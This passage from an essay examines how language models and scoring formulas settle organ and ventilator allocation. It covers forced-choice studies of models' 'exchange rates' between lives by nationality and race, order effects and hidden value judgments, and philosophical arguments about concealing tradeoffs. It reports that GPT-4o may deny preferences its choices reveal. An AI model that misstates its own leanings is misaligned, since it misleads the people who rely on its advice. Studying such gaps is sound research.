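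This explanation fits less well with some results from the earlier study, where the models chose the lighter drinker even when two patients differed only in how much they drank. The models may have treated drinking as a sign of worse health, since the prompts didn't rule that out. Running the same current models on both sets of patients, with and without the doctor's assurance, would test this. The comparison also mixes two generations of models, with only Llama 3.3 70B in both studies.

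The models' answers also depended on the format of the questions. In the main version, each model answered a long series of questions in one conversation. When Hosseini and colleagues asked every question separately, random choice fell from 83 percent of answers to 64 percent. It remained the most common answer, but a hospital that asked about one patient at a time would have received it noticeably less often.

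### Exchange rates between lives

A more notorious line of research tries to work out how many lives of one kind a model would trade for one of another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only A or B. After many such questions, with the order of the options swapped, the researchers gave each outcome a number for how strongly the model favoured it. They call that number a utility, in the economist's sense, which has nothing to do with utility as an allocation goal. For each country they then fitted a curve:

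preference = *a* × ln(number of lives) + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for two countries, and *b* is 2.3 lower for the second. Ten lives in the second country then count the same as one in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If *a* were 0.5 for both, about 100 lives would be needed. By this method, GPT-4o appeared to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

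The size of the gap depends on how consistently the model picks one side. Suppose each outcome's number has a variance of 1 and *a* is 1. A model that picks one Japanese life over one American life 95 percent of the time then has a gap of about 2.3, which equates one Japanese life with about ten American lives. If it picks the Japanese life 75 percent of the time, the gap is about 0.95, which equates one Japanese life with about 2.6 American lives. A slight but consistent preference can therefore look like a willingness to sacrifice many people. Comparing unequal numbers of lives should guard against this, because a preference that only breaks ties would disappear once one option saved more people.

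That safeguard works only if the model interprets the question as a choice about who lives and who dies, and critics doubted that it did. The question was which state of the world is preferable, and it didn't say that the people in the other option would die, so a model could be judging which news is better. The researchers answered that they had specified that the people would otherwise die, so that differences in health care between countries would not distort the results. But when one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o and its smaller version showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

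When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o answer that it was indifferent, it valued lives in different countries equally (*Randomness, Not Representation*). Neutral options also had a large effect in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tested 24 models on questions about their values. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends", between 48.2 and 100 percent of their answers were neutral.

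A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a leaning. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a "Prefer not to answer" option rarely moved a model's preferences by more than five percentage points in the cases where it did pick a side. If an institution's form accepts only one patient's name, any leaning the model has will influence the choice, but if the form also accepts "no preference", the institution may never see that leaning.

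*frontier llm race sex exchange rates* reports that a blogger, Arctotherium, later repeated the exercise on newer models, comparing people by race, sex and immigration status. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, saving a white person from terminal illness appeared to be worth an eighth as much as saving a black person. In GPT-5's answers, it appeared to be worth a twentieth as much as saving a person of any other race. In Grok 4 Fast's, all groups came out about equal. The method was similar to the original and is open to the same objections, so these ratios are poor evidence of what the models would do in a real shortage.

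In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) questioned whether such preferences are orderly enough to support an exchange rate. They took statements from the original study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. If a model's preferences are orderly, it should choose a more attractive version over a given alternative at least as often as a less attractive one. For GPT-5.4, this held across all seven versions in only 41.3 percent of comparisons, or 58.6 percent when the model reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 percent. The test is strict, because a single small drop in how often the model chose a better version counts as a failure. It also left out statements that varied only in number, such as how many people survive. The results give a reason to distrust precise exchange rates, though the study did not retest any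 of them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the same approach to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It measures which people, companies and countries each model trusts or would prefer to see gain influence. Preferring that a country gain influence differs from preferring to save its citizens, so the dashboard cannot confirm or refute the earlier figures.

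The most defensible reading is that some models lean towards certain groups when a question forces them to choose. The evidence does not justify expecting GPT-4o to let ten Americans die to save one Japanese patient. Using forced choices for allocation is still risky, because a leaning too weak to show in conversation could decide every close case.

### How an adviser can hide a choice

Britain's liver score hid its most important value in a technical limit, but the limit was public and a patient group found it before the scheme began. A language model contains billions of numerical weights, but no single weight sets how much a year of age counts relative to having a dependant. An outsider has to infer the priorities from many answers, as Dickerson and colleagues did with their eight profiles.

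Even then, a model's priorities may change with how the questions are presented, whereas a formula gives the same patient the same score regardless of the order or language of the information. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they answered the questions in one conversation, but reversed that order when each question was asked separately. In the 14 pairs, describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 36 percent of cases and never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Nearly all the changes were in pairs where the patients differed in dependants. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that translating 18 value dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of a model's answers.

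Averaging a model's choices over both orders does not always remove the effect of order. If a model picks whichever patient is listed first, it will choose each patient half the time when the order is swapped. A tester would report that it has no preference between the patients, but the listing order would still determine which one it chose in a real case.

An adviser can also present a disputed question as a settled one. Suppose 100 hospital committees must each choose between the same two patients, and 65 would choose one and 35 the other. A model that varies its answer less than 1 percent of the time will give nearly all of them the same recommendation, and none of them will learn that about a third of their colleagues would have disagreed. Dickerson and colleagues argue that this makes a decision harder to contest, because it makes one of several reasonable answers look like the authoritative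 one.

The experiments show that a model's answer depends heavily on whether the listed options include a coin flip or a neutral response. A hospital that asks "A or B?" has already excluded the coin flip and the neutral response, along with the first-order question of why there is only one kidney.

The developer's training also shapes a model's answers, and a hospital neither chose nor saw that training. Hosseini and colleagues think that training models on people's approval may lead them to favour giving everyone an equal chance, because it penalises answers that seem discriminatory. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, since the models gave fairness as their reason and chose randomly somewhat more often after longer reasoning. But the same training could have taught the models to give that reason as well as to make that choice, so their explanations cannot show whether the choice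 came from reasoning about fairness or from avoiding answers that seem discriminatory.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out how their models should behave. A hospital could learn from such a document what its adviser will favour, but only if the document is specific. A promise of fairness is compatible with giving the organ to P, who will die soonest, giving it to R, who would gain the most years, or drawing lots. Arctotherium urged AI companies to decide what they want their models to value implicitly and to write it down. For organs, companies would have to state whether dependants, past smoking and years gained should count, and which takes priority when they conflict. A company could reasonably prefer to leave those questions to hospitals, but it should then state in the document that the model will get the hospital's answers before recommending anyone.

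Mazeika and colleagues propose a more democratic source of values for language models. They built a synthetic citizens' assembly from profiles in American census data, collected its preferences and retrained a model to match them, which reduced the model's political bias. This method sets the model's values deliberately instead of leaving them to accidents of training. However, whoever designs the assembly then makes the value judgment, and the people whose profiles it used did not deliberate with one another.

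The last difficulty is scale. One doctor's odd view of who deserves a kidney affects only that doctor's patients, but when thousands of doctors consult the same model, the same kind of patient loses out everywhere. Buying models from different companies may not help much. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because they train on overlapping text, though the split over dependants shows that the older models were far from full convergence. Uniformity also has a benefit, since patients in different hospitals ought to get the same treatment, which the ventilator guidelines did not ensure. But Bobbitt wanted different rules to alternate so that no value was always sacrificed, and relying on one widely shared model would tend to sacrifice the same value each time.

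### What an adviser can reveal

Unlike a score alone, a language model can explain in ordinary words that P has the greatest need and R stands to benefit most, make the best case for each, and ask the hospital whether need or benefit matters more. A model with access to the published liver formula could have told Sarah Meredith that it ignores every year after the fifth, and worked out her position with a ten-year limit.

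The explanations that Hosseini and colleagues collected suggest that current models can at least name a value they are relying on. When a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly, its explanation nearly always mentioned the responsibility and cited fairness, but rarely included an argument for letting responsibility decide who gets the kidney. The main experiment would not have shown this, because its instructions told the models to return only their ratings and choices. DOGE's question about humanities grants likewise limited the answer to 120 characters. Both prompts restricted what the model could reveal, so an institution can make an adviser much more open just by asking for reasons and for the strongest opposing argument.

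Language models are less dependable at rerunning a decision under somebody else's values. Dickerson and colleagues gave models examples of one person's choices and found that the models still could not reproduce that person's preferences. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer from the viewpoint of particular cultures and got erratic results, even after improving the instructions. A patient who asks what would happen "if my children counted" may get a fluent answer that doesn't follow any consistent rule.

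It would be safer to have the model help a committee write a rule, describe its effects and argue against it, and then have a simple formula rank the patients. Anyone could check the ranking, and the effect of changing a weight could be calculated exactly. This would not suit decisions that depend on facts no formula anticipates, as with the dialysis patient whose abnormal kidney results were normal for her. In such cases, the model might help more by pointing out that the rule seems to give the wrong result than by choosing a patient.

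Dickerson and colleagues recommend that advisers show several plausible answers with their frequencies, make it easy to defer a decision, record each deferral, and state whose values the system represents. They also recommend checking the system after every update, because a new version may rank patients differently. The frequencies would have to come from surveys of people, because asking one model 60 times mostly produces the same answer and does not measure how divided the public is.

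### Whether doctors and officials would notice

The values in a model's advice matter less if the people who use it can spot them and correct for them. Hosseini and colleagues fear that they will not. If a model's output agrees that a patient is responsible for an illness, a doctor may assume that its recommendation reflects that judgment when it does not. This is plausible, but neither kidney study tested it, because no doctors took part.

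Dickerson and colleagues cite studies in which people judged moral advice from AI more balanced or empathetic than human advice, but were still reluctant to give a machine moral authority. Neither reaction shows whether people noticed which value the advice favoured, and they might find advice balanced because they share its assumptions.

An experiment could test whether a language model's advice disguises a value judgement. Transplant doctors would see the same two patients and the same medical facts, with advice from a model that favours either need or years of life gained. Some doctors would see only the name of the recommended patient, while others would also see the reasons. The researchers would record which patient each doctor chose, then ask which priority the advice reflected. If the advice changed the doctors' choices but they could not name its priority, it would have disguised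 a value judgement. If doctors who saw the reasons could name the priority, hospitals could easily address the problem by having models explain their recommendations.

Until somebody runs such a test, the kidney experiments are evidence of how models answer, not of how hospitals behave. They used invented patients with three or four characteristics each, and in the United States a published formula still ranks real patients. Language models have had a documented role in cancelling contracts and grants, though the officials' instructions caused much of the harm. In medicine, Hosseini and colleagues describe models that help with notes, diagnosis and treatment recommendations. If a model drafted a patient's case summary for a transplant committee, it would determine whether the committee read first about the patient's drinking or the patient's children, even though it would not choose who received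 the transplant.

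## Whether automation hides or exposes moral tradeoffs, and whether hiding them can be right

A committee that writes a formula has to put numbers on priorities it could once leave vague. But a patient who receives the resulting score may not realise that it reflects someone's priorities. Scholars disagree about which of these effects matters more, and about whether a society should make its tragic choices, in Calabresi and Bobbitt's sense, openly.

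### The case that software exposes tradeoffs

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, wrote mainly about hiring and college admissions, but their argument applies to any ranking of people:

1. People who choose between candidates can weigh their goals without stating the weights, and may not even know them.
2. Nobody can build a prediction model without specifying a target, a set of inputs and a set of past cases for it to learn from.
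3. An investigator can examine all of these, and can run the model on altered cases.
4. Therefore, an outsider can learn more about the values in an automated decision than about those in a human one.

An investigator can test a model without reading its code by changing one fact about an applicant, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes. Nobody can do this with a manager's memory of an interview. An organisation's own records may also contradict its explanation. A firm that ranks applicants by predicted attendance might say it values attendance most, but that would be hard to believe if its performance reviews had always focused on something else.

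A model can also show how much of one goal must be given up to pursue another. Suppose a college wants both high grades and a racially diverse class. It can rank the applicants in each racial group by predicted grades, take different numbers from each list, and see how far the average grade falls. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result does not determine whether the fall is worth accepting. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, similarly argue that government officials who have to state their objectives may expose tradeoffs that were previously implicit.

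The best reply to the claim that automation exposes moral tradeoffs is that it describes what an investigator with good records and full access could learn. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this objection. They want rules that make organisations keep their data and records of their design choices, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Public agencies often buy software from companies that keep its workings secret. The scholars who lost their humanities grants saw ChatGPT's answers only because they sued.

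### The case that software hides them

Narayanan and colleagues agree that automation has made officials spell out their criteria, and that this can help public debate. But they also describe a pressure in the opposite direction:

1. A committee can count years of life more easily than it can put a number on what patients deserve.
2. Any number it did choose, such as a penalty for past drinking, would meet fierce objections.
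3. A score built from data looks neutral, so the members can adopt it without having that argument.
4. Therefore, automation lets committees agree without debating values, and favours rules that maximise a total.

They do not reject such rules altogether, but think a society should adopt them through a democratic process and not because they are convenient.

Calculation need not favour total benefit over other values. The American kidney formula gives points for waiting time and a very large bonus to patients who are incompatible with almost all donors. The lung score rewards people who once donated an organ. These criteria reflect equality and desert, and programmers can add them up as easily as years of life. The British liver score was meant to maximise years of life gained, but in practice it came close to measuring need.

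The claim about agreement without debate is harder to dismiss, although the kidney committee's ten years of argument show that a formula doesn't always prevent debate. People can also avoid the debate without software. Julian Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes British doctors who wanted to ration ventilators but believed that an age limit would break discrimination law. They used "frailty" instead, which he considers a proxy for the chance of survival and for the length and quality of life afterwards. Because "frailty" sounds like a diagnosis, it hid the value judgment as well as a score could have.

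### Explicit to the developers, invisible to the public

Both sides can be right, because the people who build a system may know its goal while the people it affects do not. Diane Coyle gives an example in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. When the pandemic prevented British pupils from taking exams, teachers submitted a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each class. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, mainly to match each school's results from earlier years. This lowered the grades of the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. Small classes had too few pupils for the method, so the algorithm did not adjust their grades in this way, and affluent private schools had many small classes.

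Officials wanted to prevent grade inflation, and the developers had to turn that aim into instructions. Coyle thinks that if the aim had been announced beforehand, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. After several days of uproar, the government gave pupils the grades their teachers had predicted.

Optum's developers knew that their model predicted cost, but doctors saw only a "risk score". Kleinberg and colleagues are mostly concerned with what a court could discover, and Narayanan and colleagues with what a committee or a patient is likely to notice. A court may be able to find out what a model predicts even when committees and patients don't notice it.

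### Does open comparison damage values?

If software can hide a tradeoff from the public, it might sometimes be right to use it that way. One argument for doing so starts from the values themselves:

1. A society protects some values, such as human life, by refusing to set them against ordinary goods.
2. Making such comparisons openly weakens the refusal.
3. Scarcity makes the comparisons unavoidable.
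4. Therefore, a society may protect its values better by making some comparisons out of sight.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studies how people react to tradeoffs involving "sacred" values, which a community treats as too important to trade. A "taboo" tradeoff sets a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money, and a "tragic" tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other.

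In one experiment, students from campus political groups were far more outraged by markets in organs, votes or military service than by markets in food or legal services. Libertarians hardly minded any of them, so people disagree about what should be bought and sold.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital. In half the versions, he could either save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or keep $1,000,000 for better equipment and higher salaries. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The participants then rated the decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

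| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or the other boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, people thought worse of him for thinking hard about it. They were angriest when he deliberated and then kept the money (5.71), and least angry when he saved Johnny at once (1.51). When he had to choose between two boys, they preferred him to think hard, and which boy he saved made almost no difference to their judgment of him.

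These results give officials a motive to hide first-order decisions about how much life-saving treatment to fund, but much less reason to hide second-order decisions between patients, which are the kind most allocation rules make. People seem willing to forgive such choices if someone has taken them seriously. A program ranks patients instantly, so officials who want people to accept the ranking would do better to describe the years of deliberation behind the rule than to conceal them.

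The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that open comparison weakens a value. People who had read about the million dollars were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt contaminated and wanted to reaffirm their values, or that the story convinced them that hospitals needed more help. Either way, people first responded to the taboo tradeoff by defending life. A single questionnaire cannot show what happens after decades of such comparisons, so they could still weaken the value slowly.

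Whether a tradeoff counts as taboo or tragic also depends on how it is described. If Robert's million dollars would buy equipment that saves three other children, his choice is between lives after all. A hospital that reports this informs the public if it is true, but if the money would go to salaries, the hospital is disguising a taboo tradeoff as a tragic one.

### Danaher's argument for delegating to machines

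Another argument for concealment concerns the burden on whoever decides. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, writes about harms that a machine causes and for which no person is responsible. Most writers on the subject want to close these gaps, but he thinks that some are welcome:

1. In a tragic choice, neither obligation outweighs the other, so whoever decides leaves one of them unmet.
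2. People cope by telling themselves that there is no conflict, by delegating the decision, or by taking responsibility for it, and each of these has costs.
3. A machine that makes the decision does not suffer as a person would.
4. Therefore, people should sometimes delegate tragic choices to machines and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

The first premise comes partly from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. A man who discovers that he was married on a Saturday stops believing that it was a Friday, but a man who spends the summer in Aruba may still regret missing New York. Similarly, a doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels that she failed the other. A utilitarian could answer that she had no duty to the patient who would have benefited less. Danaher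 replies that the conflict only has to seem real to the people deciding, since that is what distresses them.

People who tell themselves there is no moral conflict gain peace of mind and avoid paralysis, but this rewards ignorance and can fail when the truth comes out. Taking responsibility for the choice develops moral character, but it brings guilt and can make the decider a scapegoat. Delegating the decision often works well. Two farmers who both want a fair division of a field, but disagree about what is fair, can ask an arbitrator to settle it. But the delegate then bears the burden, as do the people who review disturbing posts for Facebook. Danaher would use only machines that are reliable and take the moral tradeoff into account. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to judge for themselves.

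He answers four criticisms. His replies are weakest when a person wrote the rule that the machine applies, as happened in most of the allocation cases.

The first criticism is that a lottery would relieve people of the burden without any sophisticated machine. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, and notes that computers can run large ones. But he thinks other decisions, such as how to divide money among hospitals, require weighing reasons. This reply works no matter who wrote the rule, but it weakens his case if a person weighed reasons when writing the rule, because that person can also say what those reasons were.

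The second criticism is that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine allocate health-care resources are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated them themselves. Danaher gives three answers. First, delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it would not be, since the two are separate acts, like the farmers' decision to consult an arbitrator and the arbitrator's verdict. Second, people who appreciate how hard a tragic choice is should be slow to blame anyone for it. Third, perhaps nobody should have been responsible for the outcome.

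The comparison with the arbitrator fails when a person wrote the rule. An arbitrator hears both farmers and makes up his own mind, but the liver program's designers had already decided to count only five years. Even when a model learns its own weights, somebody chose its target. Danaher's other two answers may still justify blaming the designers less, but they don't excuse the designers from explaining the rule. He lists separate gaps for having nobody to give a public account, nobody to blame and nobody to pay compensation, so a society could require somebody to give a public account even if it blames nobody.

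The third criticism is that officials would use machines for the agency laundering that Rubel and colleagues describe. Danaher replies that nothing of value is laundered if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice. To prevent abuse of this excuse, he wants institutions to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests insurance funds to compensate anyone the machine harms. These measures would help, but the open discussion would give up most of the concealment, because patients who heard officials debate whether a computer should choose between young and old would learn that the choice existed.

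Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that software makes tradeoffs harder to ignore, which would add to the burden. Danaher concedes that some systems do this, but says designers can make others deliberately opaque. Such opacity is hard to reconcile with his condition that the system be reliable. Researchers found the liver score's absurd prediction about cancer only because they could test the models. An institution could let a few auditors inspect an opaque system in private, but those auditors would then bear the burden of knowing the tradeoffs hidden from everyone else.

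Most of the benefits in Danaher's argument go to the people who decide. A patient who is denied an organ loses just as much when a machine makes the choice, and may have nobody to ask about it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, praised it for challenging the assumption that accountability is always best, but she expects to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps.

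### Compromises that depend on vagueness

In a Brookings essay, Coyle makes a political argument for leaving some aims unstated. People who disagree about the purpose of prison, for example, may still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can likewise set up an emergency loan scheme without deciding whether saving jobs matters more than recovering the money. If officials automate the scheme, they have to choose an objective, and the agreement may break down. Coyle argues that compromises often work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and that being open about objectives will not resolve a conflict where people distrust the institution in charge.

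This is a good reason not to demand a complete moral theory from every committee, but it does not justify hiding the rule. The kidney committee published its 20 percent threshold, a compromise that its members could support for different reasons. The exam algorithm also shows the danger of too much vagueness, since its undeclared aim lasted only until the results came out.

### Reasons that the losers could accept

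The main argument against concealment comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. Their approach is called *accountability for reasonableness*, and the Western Cape applied it to dialysis:

1. Reasonable people disagree about who should come first, and no principle settles the matter for all of them.
2. Officials therefore cannot expect patients who lose to accept the result just because the officials think it right.
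3. Patients can judge whether a decision is fair only if they know the reasons for it, and can correct it only if they can challenge it.
4. Therefore, rationing decisions should rest on public reasons that fair-minded people consider relevant, with a way to appeal and revise them and someone to enforce these conditions.

Pittsburgh's 2020 ventilator policy met only part of this standard, because it published its reasons but did not let families challenge its goals.

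Reuben Binns, who studies the ethics of computing, similarly argues that automated decisions should meet the standard of *public reason*, which holds that people with different moral and religious beliefs should justify the rules they impose on each other with reasons all of them could accept. An official who says that the computer ranked a patient tenth has not given such a reason. Explaining that the ranking puts first the people who would die soonest could provide one.

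The standard excludes some rules, although a defender of concealment can correctly reply that it doesn't determine which rule to choose. If one organ could go to P, who needs it most, or R, who would gain the most years, there is a respectable public reason for either choice. But the Seattle committee could hardly have justified counting church work to patients who did not go to church, and DOGE could not have given most of the scholars a reason they would accept for asking whether their work related "at all" to diversity.

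Openness also has drawbacks. Two hospitals withdrew their pandemic rationing rules after people read them. But a hospital that withdraws an unpopular rule still has to ration somehow, perhaps by a method that nobody can inspect. People who know what goes into a score can also slant their answers to change it, though blood tests are hard to fake.

These arguments do not refute one humane reason for concealment, which is that a patient may not want to read a table that predicts when people like her will die. An institution can respect that by publishing the table and letting her decide whether to look. Withholding it from everyone would deprive the patients who want to know.

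### Publishing results under rival goals

The simplest remedy is for an institution to publish its target and show who would have received the good under other targets. Kleinberg and colleagues propose something similar for lawsuits, where plaintiffs could compare the outcome an employer chose to predict with others it had data on. Obermeyer and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of Optum's score.

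For the liver score, a single page could have shown how many patients under 40 and how many over 60 would receive livers if the program counted five, ten or twenty years. Most readers would have immediately understood the significance, but few could have worked it out from a list of 28 inputs. Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and Cohen built a more flexible tool for organ transplants, designed to let people without technical training explore how different policies would affect several goals at once.

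Someone still has to choose which alternatives to show, and an institution could pick only those that look worse than its own rule, so patient groups should be able to request their own comparisons. The simulations may also be wrong, particularly over long horizons. Even so, the comparisons would make the value choice harder to disguise, because people who had seen two defensible goals produce different lists would find it hard to believe that the data alone determined which patients were selected.

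### Savulescu's ethical algorithm

Savulescu wants to build values into the rule using a method he calls *collective reflective equilibrium*. Researchers first use surveys, interviews or citizens' juries to find out what the public thinks about particular cases. They then compare these judgments with several moral theories and adjust whichever seems less reasonable until the two fit together. He applies the results to ventilators in what he calls an ethical algorithm.

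In one of Savulescu's cases, a coastguard can reach either a lifeboat with one person in it or another with five before a storm sinks them both. Tossing a coin would give all six an equal chance, but only 2 of 109 people in a survey chose the coin. The rest chose to save the five. Utilitarianism supports that choice. So does *contractualism*, in the version based on what people would choose if they didn't know which of the six they were, because saving the five gives each of them a five-in-six chance instead of one in two. Since both theories and the public favor saving the larger number, Savulescu considers that view highly plausible.

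Suppose one ventilator could give either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old another 20 years of life. In such cases the public strongly favoured younger patients, although a utilitarian would be indifferent. Savulescu suggests that the younger person deserves more because they have had less life so far. He also notes that some societies, such as those in East Asia, show no preference for saving the young.

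The method makes the value judgments visible, which is its great advantage over a score with an undeclared goal. But Savulescu admits that it is not exactly clear how to decide whether to revise a theory or an intuition when they conflict, and the choice of theories can affect whether they converge. Whoever runs the exercise therefore has considerable power. They could limit that power by publishing the cases, the theories and every adjustment.

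Savulescu also co-authored *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey of the British public. Most participants supported using AI to allocate livers, and they cared more about accuracy, consistency and impartiality than about being able to interpret the decision. Someone who does not mind how a model calculates survival may still want to know whether the hospital ranks patients by survival at all, so these results do not necessarily show support for concealing that choice.

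### Learning weights from people's choices

Committees in the United States have used surveys to help set the weights for organ scores. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) went further and calculated weights from people's choices. The paper deals with kidney exchanges, in which patients with a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with each other. A computer looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets tie for the most patients, so the computer needs a rule for choosing among them.

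The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should count. Age came up most often, followed by behaviour that affects health and then by general health, and they kept these three. They then asked 289 other people to choose between the eight patient profiles that Dickerson and colleagues later gave to language models. From the answers they gave each kind of patient a score, using this formula:

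chance that people choose A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. From these scores, the formula predicts that 81 percent of people would choose the healthy patient (1 ÷ 1.236). The scores measure how far people agree, not how much more one life matters. Misread as measures of importance, they would imply that the healthy patient was worth more than four patients with skin cancer in remission. To avoid this kind of error, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties and never to reduce the number of transplants. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results hardly changed.

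In their simulations, about 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured, a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Nearly all of this difference occurred among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. A tiebreaker that sounds harmless can still determine whether patients in particular groups get treatment, as it could in Pittsburgh's ventilator policy.

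The method also contains choices that the public did not make. More people wanted dependants to count than wanted to exclude them, by 18 to 5, but the researchers dropped the subject because fewer people had mentioned it than other subjects. Their question also gave age as an example, which they accept probably made people more likely to mention it. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and say that patients, donors, surgeons and other experts would need to take part.

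The same person may also answer the same moral question differently at different times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people some of the same kidney allocation questions over ten sessions, and their answers changed often enough for it to warn that AI tools built on such choices could misrepresent people's values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that the remedy depends on why the answers change. If someone has reconsidered, the newer answer should presumably replace the older one. If they were tired or guessing, averaging the two would make more sense. A system trained on one survey lacks the data to distinguish these cases.

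Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, hope to correct for such mistakes. They describe a surgeon woken at three in the morning with a few minutes to choose which patient would get a kidney. They would start with the features of patients that people consider morally relevant, then train a model to predict what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial. People could recognise the reasons behind such a model's predictions, but not those behind a program that found its own patterns in people's words. The surgeon would probably welcome correction for tiredness, but other corrections are more contentious. For instance, whoever decides that sympathy for a patient's children is a bias has made a moral judgment and presented it as an improvement in accuracy.

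Indecision is not always a mistake either. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), a study of people who cannot choose, cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on "parity", the idea that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A survey that requires a choice will record a preference even for someone who has none. Many people chose to flip a coin between kidney patients when Dickerson and colleagues gave them that option.

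### Should the public's preferences decide?

Eline Bunnik's *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* objects to building allocation systems on public preferences, partly because the evidence about those preferences is inconclusive. In an Australian survey, the public cared most about equity, while health professionals favoured utility. A British study found that the public preferred saving the most lives to treating the sickest first, and people in German discussion groups could not choose between urgency and success.

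Her deeper objection is that a preference may be wrong even if nearly everyone shares it. Studies consistently find that the public wants patients' responsibility for their own illness to count against them. Bunnik replies that addiction is a treatable illness with causes largely beyond a patient's control, and that excluding patients with addiction conflicts with the equal worth of persons. A model that learned from public choices would turn the public's attitude into a weight and apply it to every patient.

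Bunnik is right that majority support alone cannot make a rule fair, and surveys are more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling who is right. But experts who overrule the public are also relying on a value, and they should say so. If a transplant service refuses to penalise past drinking, it can publish both the survey and its reasons for departing from it. Bunnik herself asks policymakers to state the weights they give to competing values and to monitor the effects.

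### Lotteries among near-equals

Some of that disagreement will remain however long a committee deliberates, and a lottery is one honest way to deal with it. Savulescu's survey shows that few people want a coin toss between one life and five. The case for a lottery is stronger when patients' claims are close, either because the predictions do not distinguish between them or because the values do not clearly favour one patient.

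Somebody has to decide how close patients' scores must be to count as tied. With equal weights on urgency and years gained, P, Q and R scored 7, 10 and 11.5. If the hospital treats patients within two points of the leader as tied, Q and R enter the lottery. If the margin is five points, P enters too.

| Patients in the lottery | Average years gained | Years lost compared with choosing R |
|---|---|---|
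| Q and R | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| P, Q and R | 11.3 | 3.7 |

A narrow lottery gives up few years of life and reflects how small the difference between Q and R is. A wide lottery gives P, who is closest to death, a one-in-three chance of getting the organ, but gives up about a quarter of the years it could have added. How large a difference still counts as a tie is another value judgment, so the hospital should publish its choice, and the years that choice gives up, before it knows the patients' names.
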